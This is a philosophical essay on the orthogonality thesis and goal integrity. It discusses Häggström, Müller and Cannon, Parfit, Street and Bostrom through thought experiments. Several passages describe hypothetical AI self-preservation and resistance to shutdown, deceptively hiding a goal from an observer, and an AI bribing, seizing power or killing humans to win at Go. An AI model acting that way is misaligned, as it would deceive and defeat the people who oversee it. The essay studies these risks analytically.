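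In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine goal integrity. Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asked which kinds of choice would then be more likely than chance. Preserving one's desires was among them, but self-preservation and acquiring resources were not. This is only a bias, and Gallow describes an agent that does better by letting its goal change. The agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. It would never press the left button if it protected its goal, but it can press it every other time if it lets the goal change back and forth.

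In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to it. For example, someone who loses all interest in learning the piano is not irrational to stop practising, because they no longer have the goal that practising would serve.

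This seems right about goals that lapse, and the argument for goal integrity doesn't show that goals never lapse. It seems less convincing about a maximiser that deliberately switches goals. When it makes the decision, it still wants as many paperclips as possible over the whole future, and it can foresee that switching will result in 999,000 fewer. It would knowingly be choosing the worse option by the only standard it has at that moment.

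### The offer of 10^17 paperclips

Goal integrity can give way when an agent expects that changing its goal will serve its current goal better. Häggström gives an example in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A more powerful AI that aims to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal.

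The maximiser can't get the reward by acting like a friend of ecosystems while secretly keeping its old goal, because the stronger AI can read its source code and the reward is for changing the goal itself. The pretence would work if the stronger AI could see only its behaviour. Miller and colleagues conclude from such cases that an agent will usually have reason to change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its present one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

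Häggström notes that the example depends on how the maximiser makes decisions. It works under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, but seems to fail under functional decision theory. This newer and more controversial theory is partly an attempt to let agents make themselves immune to this kind of blackmail.

The maximiser changes its final goal here without judging that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips, and it would have adopted almost any other goal on the same terms. It is like the ambitious doctor in the emergency department example, who would take a pill to make himself care about patients if the hospital promoted only doctors who really cared. The example therefore does little to support critics who expect intelligent agents to discover better goals. It shows only that instrumental reasoning can sometimes lead an agent to replace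 its original goal.

Such a change can have consequences that the original agent would have hated. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. So that they can trust each other, both rewrite their goals to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 40 million of each item, and giving in would leave 200 million thumbtacks and no paperclips.

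By their present goal, war is worth 0.5 × 40 million + 0.5 × 40 million = 40 million, and giving in is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 million = 100 million. They give in, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It agreed to both changes, and each made sense by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by adding a rule to its goal at the first change against accepting any later change that was worse by its original standard.

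Miller and colleagues call the orthogonality thesis "strong" if it requires every pairing of intelligence and goal to be possible in every environment, and "weak" if it requires each pairing to be possible in at least one. The ultimatum is an objection only to the strong version.

The pressure on goals is greatest when many agents with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive. Suppose each agent devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing other agents, for example by really caring about keeping its promises to them. If a higher p brings in more resources, and agents with slightly fewer resources than their neighbours die, then p will rise towards 1 in the survivors. An agent that began as a paperclip maximiser would then care only a little about paperclips. The agents could avoid this by agreeing to limit p, but each would have reason to fear that the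 others were cheating. Miller and colleagues add that the survivors might all end up with nearly the same goal, but stress that this is only a possibility. The agents would have converged on that goal because it helped them survive, not because they had recognised it as worthwhile.

(Arbital uses "weak" and "strong" differently. Its weak version is just the possibility claim, and its strong version adds that the agent need not have a blind spot or any other defect. The ultimatum refutes neither, since it would tempt a perfectly sound agent with almost any goal.)

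### Lindenfors's question

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximiser, with its supreme intelligence, could not rise above its petty interest in paperclips. He thought it could surely see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental measure of value, and then switch to that goal.

Häggström answered that this would contradict the assumption of the thought experiment. If the AI switched goals for that reason, its final goal had all along been something like "maximise paperclips until you find a worthier goal by such and such a measure, and then pursue that instead". A true paperclip maximiser has no such measure among its goals, so the pettiness of its goal gives it no reason to change it.

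Miller and colleagues treat another apparent exception in the same way. An AI that is supposed to want X may keep an internal record of how much X it has achieved. If it finds a way to raise that number directly, it may stop pursuing X. They conclude that we were mistaken about its goal, which was always to raise the number. In both cases the agent appears to abandon its final goal, and the defender responds by redescribing the goal.

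Such revisions are sometimes correct. If a man who claims to love opera stops going once his employer no longer sits in the next box, we can reasonably conclude that he never loved opera. But if we revise the description every time an agent changes its mind, no agent could count as having abandoned a final goal on reflection. Goal integrity would be true by definition, and we could learn nothing from it about whether intelligent agents reconsider what they care about.

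Häggström comes close to this objection later in the paper, admitting that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it". He assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, such as maximising paperclips, but that assumption is part of the theory he is defending. If there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, such a goal might not be stable. Häggström doubts that there are, but he gives no reason in his answer.

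The defender has other replies that are not circular. One, from Arbital, is that the maximiser need not disagree with us about value at all. It works out which actions lead to more paperclips, which is a question of fact. It may be able to predict exactly what Lindenfors would say about its goal, but pettiness is not a factor in its calculations. When it rewrites its own program, it evaluates the new version only by how many paperclips that version will make.

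Bostrom replies by considering what would happen if the maximiser did come to believe that its goal was petty. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a belief can never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the belief on its own would not change what the maximiser does. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong, since a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh any motive that came from the belief.

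Both replies describe a mind governed by its desire for paperclips. A critic may doubt that such a mind could also be brilliant, because brilliance may require a habit of questioning everything, including one's own goals. To answer this, the defender needs an actual design, and AIXI is not enough because the simplest designs of its kind cannot modify themselves. Arbital reports that by early 2017 researchers had described agents that can reason about their own workings, rewrite themselves and keep whatever utility function they started with. This is better evidence than the answer to Lindenfors, since it doesn't depend on how we describe the goal. However, the computing time these agents need grows roughly as a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. A critic can still hold that practical versions would work only for some goals, but has yet to explain why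 making the calculation faster should rule out paperclips.

### From a possible agent to a real one

If these arguments succeed, an agent could be both superintelligent and devoted to paperclips. That would refute the view that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it wouldn't show how likely such an agent is.

Armstrong accepts that the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams with particular methods, and that these teams will probably aim at a small part of the space of possible goals. Gallow similarly notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire.

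Even a real paperclip maximiser would be a catastrophe only if it could gain power over people and found doing so worthwhile. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that there is still no satisfactory general proof that agents with most final goals would seek power. It is fairly easy to argue that an unrivalled agent would do so if it wanted as many paperclips as possible, because the goal has no upper limit and any matter might be useful. An AI that wanted exactly one box of paperclips would have much less use for extra resources.

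The arguments also do not rule out the incompleteness that Armstrong could not exclude. Arbital reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that powerful but limited AIs can keep only certain goals stable when they reflect on themselves. These might be goals about their own sensory data, because such goals are the easiest to check when an AI retrains itself. The orthogonality thesis would then be false for the machines that matter most, but this would not support the hope that intelligence leads to good values, because concern for human beings might be one of the goals that no such machine could keep.

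## Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays

Lindenfors called the maximiser's interest in paperclips petty, which assumes that reason can find fault with a final goal. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) tried to show that it can. He imagined a man who cares a great deal, and equally, about his pleasure and pain on every future day except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. The man chooses an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday, even though he will mind the pain as much as anyone would once Tuesday comes.

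Parfit's man is not mistaken about any fact. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. He does not think the suffering will toughen him or atone for anything.

His choice is also logical, given what he wants. If he gives each unit of pain a value of −1 on most days and 0 on a future Tuesday, an operation with 10 units of pain is worth 0 on Tuesday, and one with a single unit is worth −1 on Wednesday. He picks the option with the higher value, just as Ana did when she ordered her table.

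### Why Parfit thinks the preference is irrational

If we ask the man why he prefers the agony, his only answer is that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit replies that this is no reason, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. In a later interview, Parfit (1995) compared the man with people who put off an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse. Pain in the distant future, like pain on a Tuesday, will be just as painful when it comes, and just as much ours.

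Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He thinks many odd desires are not open to such criticism, and that people who love cold showers or hate the squeak of chalk are not making a mistake. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon and calls this desire "an excellent whim".

Parfit objects to preferences that draw an arbitrary line. Another of his imaginary men cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. A third man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further off. The blog post *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) describes the fault as a failure to treat like cases alike, and says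 that a more coherent set of desires would not make an exception of Tuesdays. This is a demanding sense of "coherent", because the preferences of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays contain no contradiction at any one time and do not go in a circle, as they would if he preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Many philosophers hold that we have most reason to do whatever we would want to do if we knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. One of them might say that nobody who thought clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit answers that this is trivial if "thinking clearly" is defined to rule out such desires. (Häggström's reply to Lindenfors had a similar problem.) If it is a factual claim, Parfit thinks it is hard to predict whether it is true. But critics of the orthogonality thesis need a very similar factual claim, that no highly intelligent agent would have such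 a desire. Parfit argues only that the desire would be open to criticism in anyone who had it.

Parfit (2001) later distinguished between having a reason and being rational. A hotel guest who mistakenly thinks the building is burning may act rationally in jumping into a canal, but has no real reason to jump. For someone who knows all the relevant facts, what is rational is the same as what there is reason to do. The Tuesday man knows these facts, so ignorance does not excuse his indifference.

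Parfit also used indifference to agony against subjectivism about reasons, the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. In Edward's account of the argument, a person who does not care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it, but subjectivism implies that they have none. A subjectivist could reply that future desires should count too. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, and perhaps that gives him a reason today to avoid it.

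None of this extends easily to the paperclip maximiser. It will never regret its goal as the man regrets his choice every Tuesday, and it draws no arbitrary line, since it values every paperclip equally. To criticise it, we would need Parfit's broader principle that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. People disagree much more about what is worth wanting than about whether the day of the week changes how bad agony is.

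### Street's defence

The philosopher Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), arguing that a truly coherent person with this indifference would be very strange but not clearly irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, describes her two versions of the man.

In the version closest to Parfit's text, the man's preferences change at midnight. Suppose his clinic charges £20 to move an appointment. On Monday he pays to exchange a mild operation on Wednesday for an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he pays to change it back, so he has spent £40 to end up where he started. If he were cleverer, he would make sure on Monday that he could not cancel, much as the maximiser protects its goal. But then it is almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday, and we may think the Monday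 man is being cruel to someone else rather than foolish about himself.

In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, has the same preferences all week. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. Perhaps his species evolved this way. If the pain does not make him suffer on Tuesdays, it seems sensible of him to have his operations then.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy does not care about Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon and lost track of the days, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. The post then imagines a machine that can produce any experience, and has Indy choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with his detachment switched off so that it feels as bad as on any other day. Choosing Wednesday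 would show that he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would make him seem as irrational as Parfit's man.

The objection shows that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. But it relies on our intuition that choosing the worse suffering would be irrational, and Street can ask what standard makes it irrational if it fits everything Indy values. In her view, what someone has reason to do depends on the values that person already has, and nobody is committed to any particular values just by being an agent. She says that an "ideally coherent Caligula", whose perfectly consistent values include torturing people, would have reason to torture them, although she suggests distinguishing reasons in general from what we ordinarily call moral reasons.

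Kantian philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard deny that a fully coherent Caligula is possible, because they hold that anyone who acts for reasons is thereby committed to certain values. This view threatens the orthogonality thesis more than Parfit's does, since Parfit agrees with Street that the Tuesday man is possible and disagrees only about whether he is irrational. But a slightly incoherent Caligula might still be a brilliant planner.

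### Cleverness, practical wisdom and Hume

The dispute is much older than Parfit. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target one has set oneself. It is admirable if the target is good and mere cunning if it is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness and also the ability to see which target is right. Aristotle thought nobody could have that second ability without good character.

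Bostrom's "intelligence" is close to Aristotle's cleverness. *Architectural Wisdom* similarly distinguishes intelligence from wisdom in machines, though it concedes that the boundary is not sharp. It argues that more computing power and better data will not turn intelligence into wisdom, so developers have to add wisdom separately. Aristotle thought people acquire wisdom over many years, as they learn to care about the right things, rather than adding it to a finished mind.

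Hume gave reason a much smaller role. He wrote that reason is the slave of the passions, meaning that it discovers facts and connections but cannot by itself give us a goal. He argued that a passion is neither true nor false, so it cannot conflict with reason. For example, he said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. He allowed that a passion can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears a harmless snake because they think it is venomous. On this view, a person with Aristotle's practical wisdom is just a clever person whose desires we approve of.

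Everitt and colleagues take Hume's view to mean that an advanced AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. But a Humean can allow the AI to reach that conclusion, as long as the conclusion alone does not change what the AI does. Parfit replies to Hume that we have reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire can be irrational without being false if it gives us no reason to act.

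### Working out what a good holiday would be

Hume's account is most convincing if people know exactly what they want before they start to reason. Aristotle says that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. This can seem to agree with Hume, but David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975) that what contributes to an end includes what the end consists in, as well as the means to it. Much of our deliberation is about what would count as a good life or a good holiday.

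Suppose Maria has a week off in August and wants a good holiday. She can't compare prices yet, because she doesn't know what she is looking for. She first thinks of resting on a beach, but remembers that last year she was bored by the third day. The holiday she remembers most fondly was a wet walking tour with her brother. She wonders whether she enjoyed the walking or his company, and realises that she has hardly seen him since. She decides that a good holiday this year would be a week outdoors with him. He has a bad knee, so they can't walk far, and she settles on a canal boat before looking up prices.

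Finding a cheap boat is means-end reasoning, but the earlier steps are harder to classify, because the week on the canal will be the holiday itself rather than a means of producing a good one, as carpentry is a means of producing a table.

We could still describe the whole process as means-end reasoning. Perhaps Maria wanted all along to be as satisfied as possible when she looked back in September, and used her memories to predict how satisfied each holiday would make her. If she expected to rate the beach 4 out of 10 and the boat 8, she would choose the boat. A machine that is intelligent in Bostrom's sense could make these predictions for her, perhaps more accurately.

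But Maria may not have started with any such standard. When she realised how rarely she saw her brother, she may have come to think that seeing him mattered more than enjoying herself, and she might have chosen the boat even if she expected to like the beach better. In that case she was deciding what she wanted as she went along. Someone just as clever could have started with the same vague wish, reasoned equally well and gone climbing alone.

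So specifying a vague end can involve more than finding means to it. This is a problem for the idea that every agent starts with a complete utility function, but much less so for the orthogonality thesis. Maria relied on her other concerns, and a mind with different concerns would have reached a different conclusion. Even a paperclip maximiser may have to decide whether a clip too small to hold any paper counts as a paperclip, but it can do this without asking whether paperclips are worth making.

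The philosopher John McDowell gave knowledge a larger role in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge, and that no set of rules could fully capture it. Suppose that a patient in the emergency department has gone very quiet. A kind doctor sees a frightened man whom somebody should talk to. The doctor who cares only about promotion may notice the same silence and even predict that the man will complain later, but he does not see it as a reason to go over. Hume would say that this doctor knows everything the kind doctor knows and lacks only her concern, but McDowell thinks he is missing knowledge of what the situation requires.

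This disagreement affects the orthogonality thesis only if the ambitious doctor's blindness makes him worse at getting what he wants. McDowell doubted that outsiders could predict how people with a moral concern would judge new cases if they didn't try to understand that concern from the inside. An indifferent agent might therefore be worse at predicting people. But a novelist can understand a murderer without sharing his motives, and perhaps an indifferent agent could understand a moral concern in the same way.

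### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom takes no position on whether the Tuesday man is irrational. He says only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since he could be excellent at prediction and planning. Likewise, Bostrom argues that even if there are objective moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, an agent might be unable to grasp them and still be very good at reaching its goals. This is why he formulated the thesis in terms of intelligence and not rationality.

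*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that means-end reasoning is just one part of general rationality and so may not be neatly separable from the ability to discern goals. On this view, we have no more reason to expect an AI to be good only at means-end reasoning than to expect it to reason well about everything except black holes. The essay also suggests that an AI might work out that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational, as humans did even though evolution shaped them to reproduce.

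However, an AI that could not reason about black holes would make false predictions about them, whereas the Tuesday man predicts his pain correctly. Also, the people who judged his preference irrational did not share it, so they did not have to give up anything they wanted.

The objection is more plausible as a claim about learning. To learn from experience, a mind has to treat like cases alike. A mind that expected bread to be poisonous on Tuesdays, for no reason, would predict poorly. A system that has learned to avoid arbitrary exceptions in its beliefs may be less likely to acquire them in its preferences. But this would make the Tuesday man's preference unlikely in an intelligent machine but not impossible, and it would not count against wanting paperclips.

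Bostrom also answers an objection about motivation. A critic might argue that a more intelligent agent will have more true beliefs, and that some true beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad, motivate anyone who holds them. This objection fails if Hume was right about motivation, but Bostrom offers three replies that would work even if Hume was wrong.

One possibility, as with the maximiser, is that a stronger desire could win out. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, a committed moral realist (someone who believes in objective moral facts) would answer that moral beliefs would be the strongest motives. Ordinary experience suggests otherwise, because people often do things they sincerely believe are wrong. The realist can say that these people have not fully understood that their actions are wrong. But if nobody counts as fully understanding this until they stop, the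 claim is true by definition and can't help us predict what machines will do.

An agent might also be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs in question. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps an organism survive, which need not be true belief. The comparison is imperfect, since developers will presumably try to build AI that believes what is true. Still, Bostrom needs only the claim that skill at reaching goals does not guarantee true beliefs about every subject. A maximiser may not need true beliefs about what is worthwhile, even though it needs them about how steel bends.

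Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that someone might build a powerful system with nothing like human beliefs or desires, so that no belief could motivate it. Natural selection is a rough example, since it produced eyes and wings without believing or wanting anything. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* says such an AI is hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as belief-like. To plan in an unfamiliar world, an AI would surely need some record of what that world is like, which already sounds like a set of beliefs. If it had no desires, we could say it had a final goal only in Armstrong's sense of reliably bringing about the same result from different starting points.

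The reply about rationality is the strongest, because it does not require us to settle how beliefs motivate. But using it means conceding that, if discerning worthwhile goals is part of rationality or wisdom, Bostrom's thesis does not imply that a fully rational or wise agent could want only paperclips. Many readers take the thesis to mean that we cannot work out what we should want by reasoning. That claim is closer to Hume's view and needs a separate argument.

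Bostrom's argument still works if machines can become very good planners without acquiring the rest of rationality. He presents this as a possibility. Parfit's imaginary man makes it easier to believe, but one example of a single odd preference does not prove it for every goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* recommends acting for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophical objections are uncertain and a mistake could be disastrous.

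## The Go program that might reflect on its goal

The case for caution depends on an argument about superintelligence that may contain a logical mistake. Müller and Cannon reconstruct it in three lines:

- Premise 1: Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
- Premise 2: Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

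The paper calls premise 1 the singularity claim, because people often call the moment when AI becomes superintelligent "the singularity". Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. The paper accepts both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

In premise 1, "intelligence" seems to mean general intelligence, since a superintelligence is supposed to outdo humans in nearly every field, presumably including ethics. In premise 2, it means only instrumental intelligence, the capacity to find good means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument commits the fallacy of equivocation and its conclusion does not follow.

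Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because the thesis would then be true of only one part of a superintelligence's abilities, and the other parts might still limit its goals. Similarly, the number of bedrooms in a hotel doesn't limit the climates it could stand in, but having a natural ski slope does.

### Too narrow or too reflective

The obvious fix is to use the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. Müller and Cannon try this with each sense and find a different problem each time.

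If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess, are extremely good at reaching their goals and threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. Omohundro imagined a more worrying chess computer, which works out that it will play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no risk of being switched off. But this machine is dangerous only because it can stop thinking about chess moves and consider the world outside the game.

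If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine can consider the wider picture, but it should then be able to consider its goals too. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing because something more important comes up. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that is better than humans at every kind of thinking could not do the same.

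Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, give a different explanation of why AlphaZero is harmless. Its goal is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it instead wanted to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. They call a desire "productive" if it can guide behaviour in many different situations. The desire for as many paperclips as possible is very productive, because almost anything might help or hinder making them. They argue that AlphaZero's desire, which is not very productive, could never give rise to a more productive one, however good AlphaZero became at chess.

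*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* objects that new goals can come from training, which can change the system itself, as well as from thinking about how to achieve old goals. A program that learns the computer game StarCraft starts with no goals and ends up with the goal of winning. In a complex enough environment, training might produce a goal that applies much more widely.

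This exchange suggests that, to become dangerous, a Go program like AlphaGo would need to know about the world and have a goal that extends beyond the board, such as winning as many games as possible against anyone, anywhere. It would then have a reason to think about electricity. Nothing so far shows that it would also need to be able to question whether winning is worthwhile.

### The thoughts of AlphaGo+++

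Müller and Cannon try to show that it would have this ability anyway. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo with superhuman instrumental intelligence, and list 14 thoughts it might have. People who worry about superintelligence assume the program could have four of them. It could realise that it cannot win if it is turned off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that it should therefore kill all humans.

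The other ten thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible to the Go program. They include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is better to keep a promise than to break it (other things being equal), and that some things are more important than winning at Go. The list strengthens their question of why a machine that can recognise what is relevant would not apply that ability to its own goals. They write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

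However, the ten thoughts differ in kind. One is that world domination would involve suppressing others, who might suffer. This is largely a prediction, and a program that could not make it would be bad at dominating the world. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. A program with the goal of winning would have good reason to agree, because inconsistent goals would lead it to undo its own work. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that AlphaGo+++ could have both thoughts. They only have to explain why it might never conclude that something matters more than winning.

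### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon mention four ways in which reflection might fail to change a superintelligence. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the revision. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström goes through the same list in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect, since by definition it can do every kind of thinking that humans can. He also rejects the idea that it might revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. If AlphaGo+++ announced that it had lost interest in Go but carried on exactly as before, its goal would not have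 changed.

Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. People seem to find it useful to look at their lives from outside, and they do this more than other animals. Häggström admits that it would be a wild extrapolation to guess that a superintelligence would do it even more. How often it reflects may depend on how people design it.

He expects that, because of goal integrity, reflection would rarely or never lead the program to revise its goal, except in cases like the offer of 10^17 paperclips. AlphaGo+++ would judge any new goal by how many games it would win.

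The human example shows that an intelligent agent can revise its goals, which the orthogonality thesis allows. To refute the thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that no sufficiently intelligent agent could keep a goal such as winning at Go after reflecting on it.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the word "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. All 14 thoughts are weakly accessible to AlphaGo+++, because we can consider them and it is at least as capable as we are. But more intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, an agent that knows a lot of astronomy will find it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

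AlphaGo+++ might therefore reject some of the thoughts on the list because it is intelligent enough to see that they are false. One of them is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means the number of games the program wins, and that number stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility, so the program would be right to reject the thought. Häggström treats the thought about promises the same way, taking "better" to mean better for winning at Go.

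This seems fine for "utility", which in decision theory always belongs to a particular agent, but it is less convincing for "better". A superintelligence would know that people who say it is better to keep a promise are not making a claim about Go.

Häggström therefore considers meanings that do not depend on the program's goal. For example, "killing all humans has negative utility" might mean that killing them would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. AlphaGo+++ could work out that this is true, and might then think, "Yes, but so what?", because it cares about Go and not about that total. Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and always correctly say what it ought to do when asked, but still have no wish to do it.

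So AlphaGo+++ can have all the thoughts on the list, as people normally mean them, and may even accept that they are true. Müller and Cannon are right that it would be arbitrary to keep these thoughts from it. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require us to keep them from it, because the thesis is about what agents want, not what they can think.

### Whether the argument equivocates

Häggström answers the charge of equivocation by claiming that all intelligence is instrumental. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. Even when the maximiser reasons that it should give up its goal in return for a mountain of paperclips, it is trying to get more paperclips. If he is right, there is only one kind of intelligence, and both premises are about it.

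This claim is hard to assess, because we can nearly always find some goal that thinking serves. We could say that Maria's thoughts about her week off served the goal of having a good holiday. But she was trying to work out what a good holiday would be, and calling her thinking instrumental does not explain how she did it.

The argument for existential risk does not need such a strong claim. We can take "intelligence" in both premises to mean skill at reaching goals in all the areas that matter for gaining power, such as engineering, strategy and persuasion. An AI with enough of this skill would be hard to control whether or not it ever questioned its goals. It might not have to be a superintelligence, since Dung thinks superiority in a few strategically important areas could be enough to overpower humanity. Premise 2 would then mean that this broad skill can be combined with almost any goal.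 This removes the equivocation, but premise 2 needs more support than it would if it were only about playing Go.

When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers online, one reader asked why an instrumental intelligence could not improve itself and take over. They replied that such an intelligence would be very limited, and that an AI general enough to be an existential risk would be too general for orthogonality to hold. But whether that much generality excludes orthogonality is the point in dispute. They have shown that the AI could think about its goals, and the repaired argument can accept that.

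Another reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample, since it is highly general and its goal is stable. But AIXI cannot revise its goal, as Müller and Cannon had noted in the paper, so it can't show what would happen if a machine did reason about its goals.

They also said that their aim was modest. They wanted to find a sound version of the standard argument, not to prove that AI poses no existential risk, and they admitted that premise 1 might not need to say that AI would definitely escape human control. The charge of equivocation succeeds against the original three-line argument but not against the repaired one.

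Müller and Cannon consider two other ways to save the argument. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for reflection to discover. They think anyone who warns of existential risk would then have to admit that extinction is bad only according to their own ethics, and could not even discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about objective moral truths but still debates ethical questions almost daily.

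The other is to assume that an AI could know what is right without being motivated to do it. Müller and Cannon ask whether this is possible, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. The second question is misplaced, because an AI that lacks moral motivation may have other motivations, as AlphaGo+++ would still be motivated to win at Go.

### Three conditions for moral truth to change a goal

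Unlike Hume, Kant thought that a more rational being would both understand morality better and be more strongly moved to act on it. Häggström identifies three conditions that would all have to hold for moral truth to redirect a superintelligence:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are. (Philosophers more often use this term for the view that moral statements can be true or false.)
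- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths will act on them.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He concedes that if it holds, AlphaGo+++ could be expected to give up its obsession with Go.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, defended the hopeful view that a superintelligence would be ethical. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues similarly that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The phrase "genuine moral agent" may assume what Häggström's third condition is supposed to provide. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) also says that the hope depends on three premises, and concludes that it would be "folly" to bet humanity's future on all of them.

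The individual conditions have considerable support among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

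Even these philosophers may not believe anything as strong as Häggström's third condition. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least a minimal motivation to act on it. A strong desire to win at Go could easily outweigh a minimal motivation to spare people. Many internalists also add a condition that a superintelligence might not meet, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.

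Dung has a more basic objection, which applies even to the strongest form of internalism. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice but never feel any urge to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and only uses the word as other people do. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not make a superintelligence behave well. If AlphaGo+++ said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

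A critic could reply that AlphaGo+++ would then lack a kind of understanding that humans have, so it would not be superintelligent in every domain. This may be true, but it is reassuring only if the gap makes the program less able to achieve its goal. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large part of Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals must be empty. That would follow if every highly intelligent agent had to understand those truths fully, but Bostrom denies that instrumental skill requires this.

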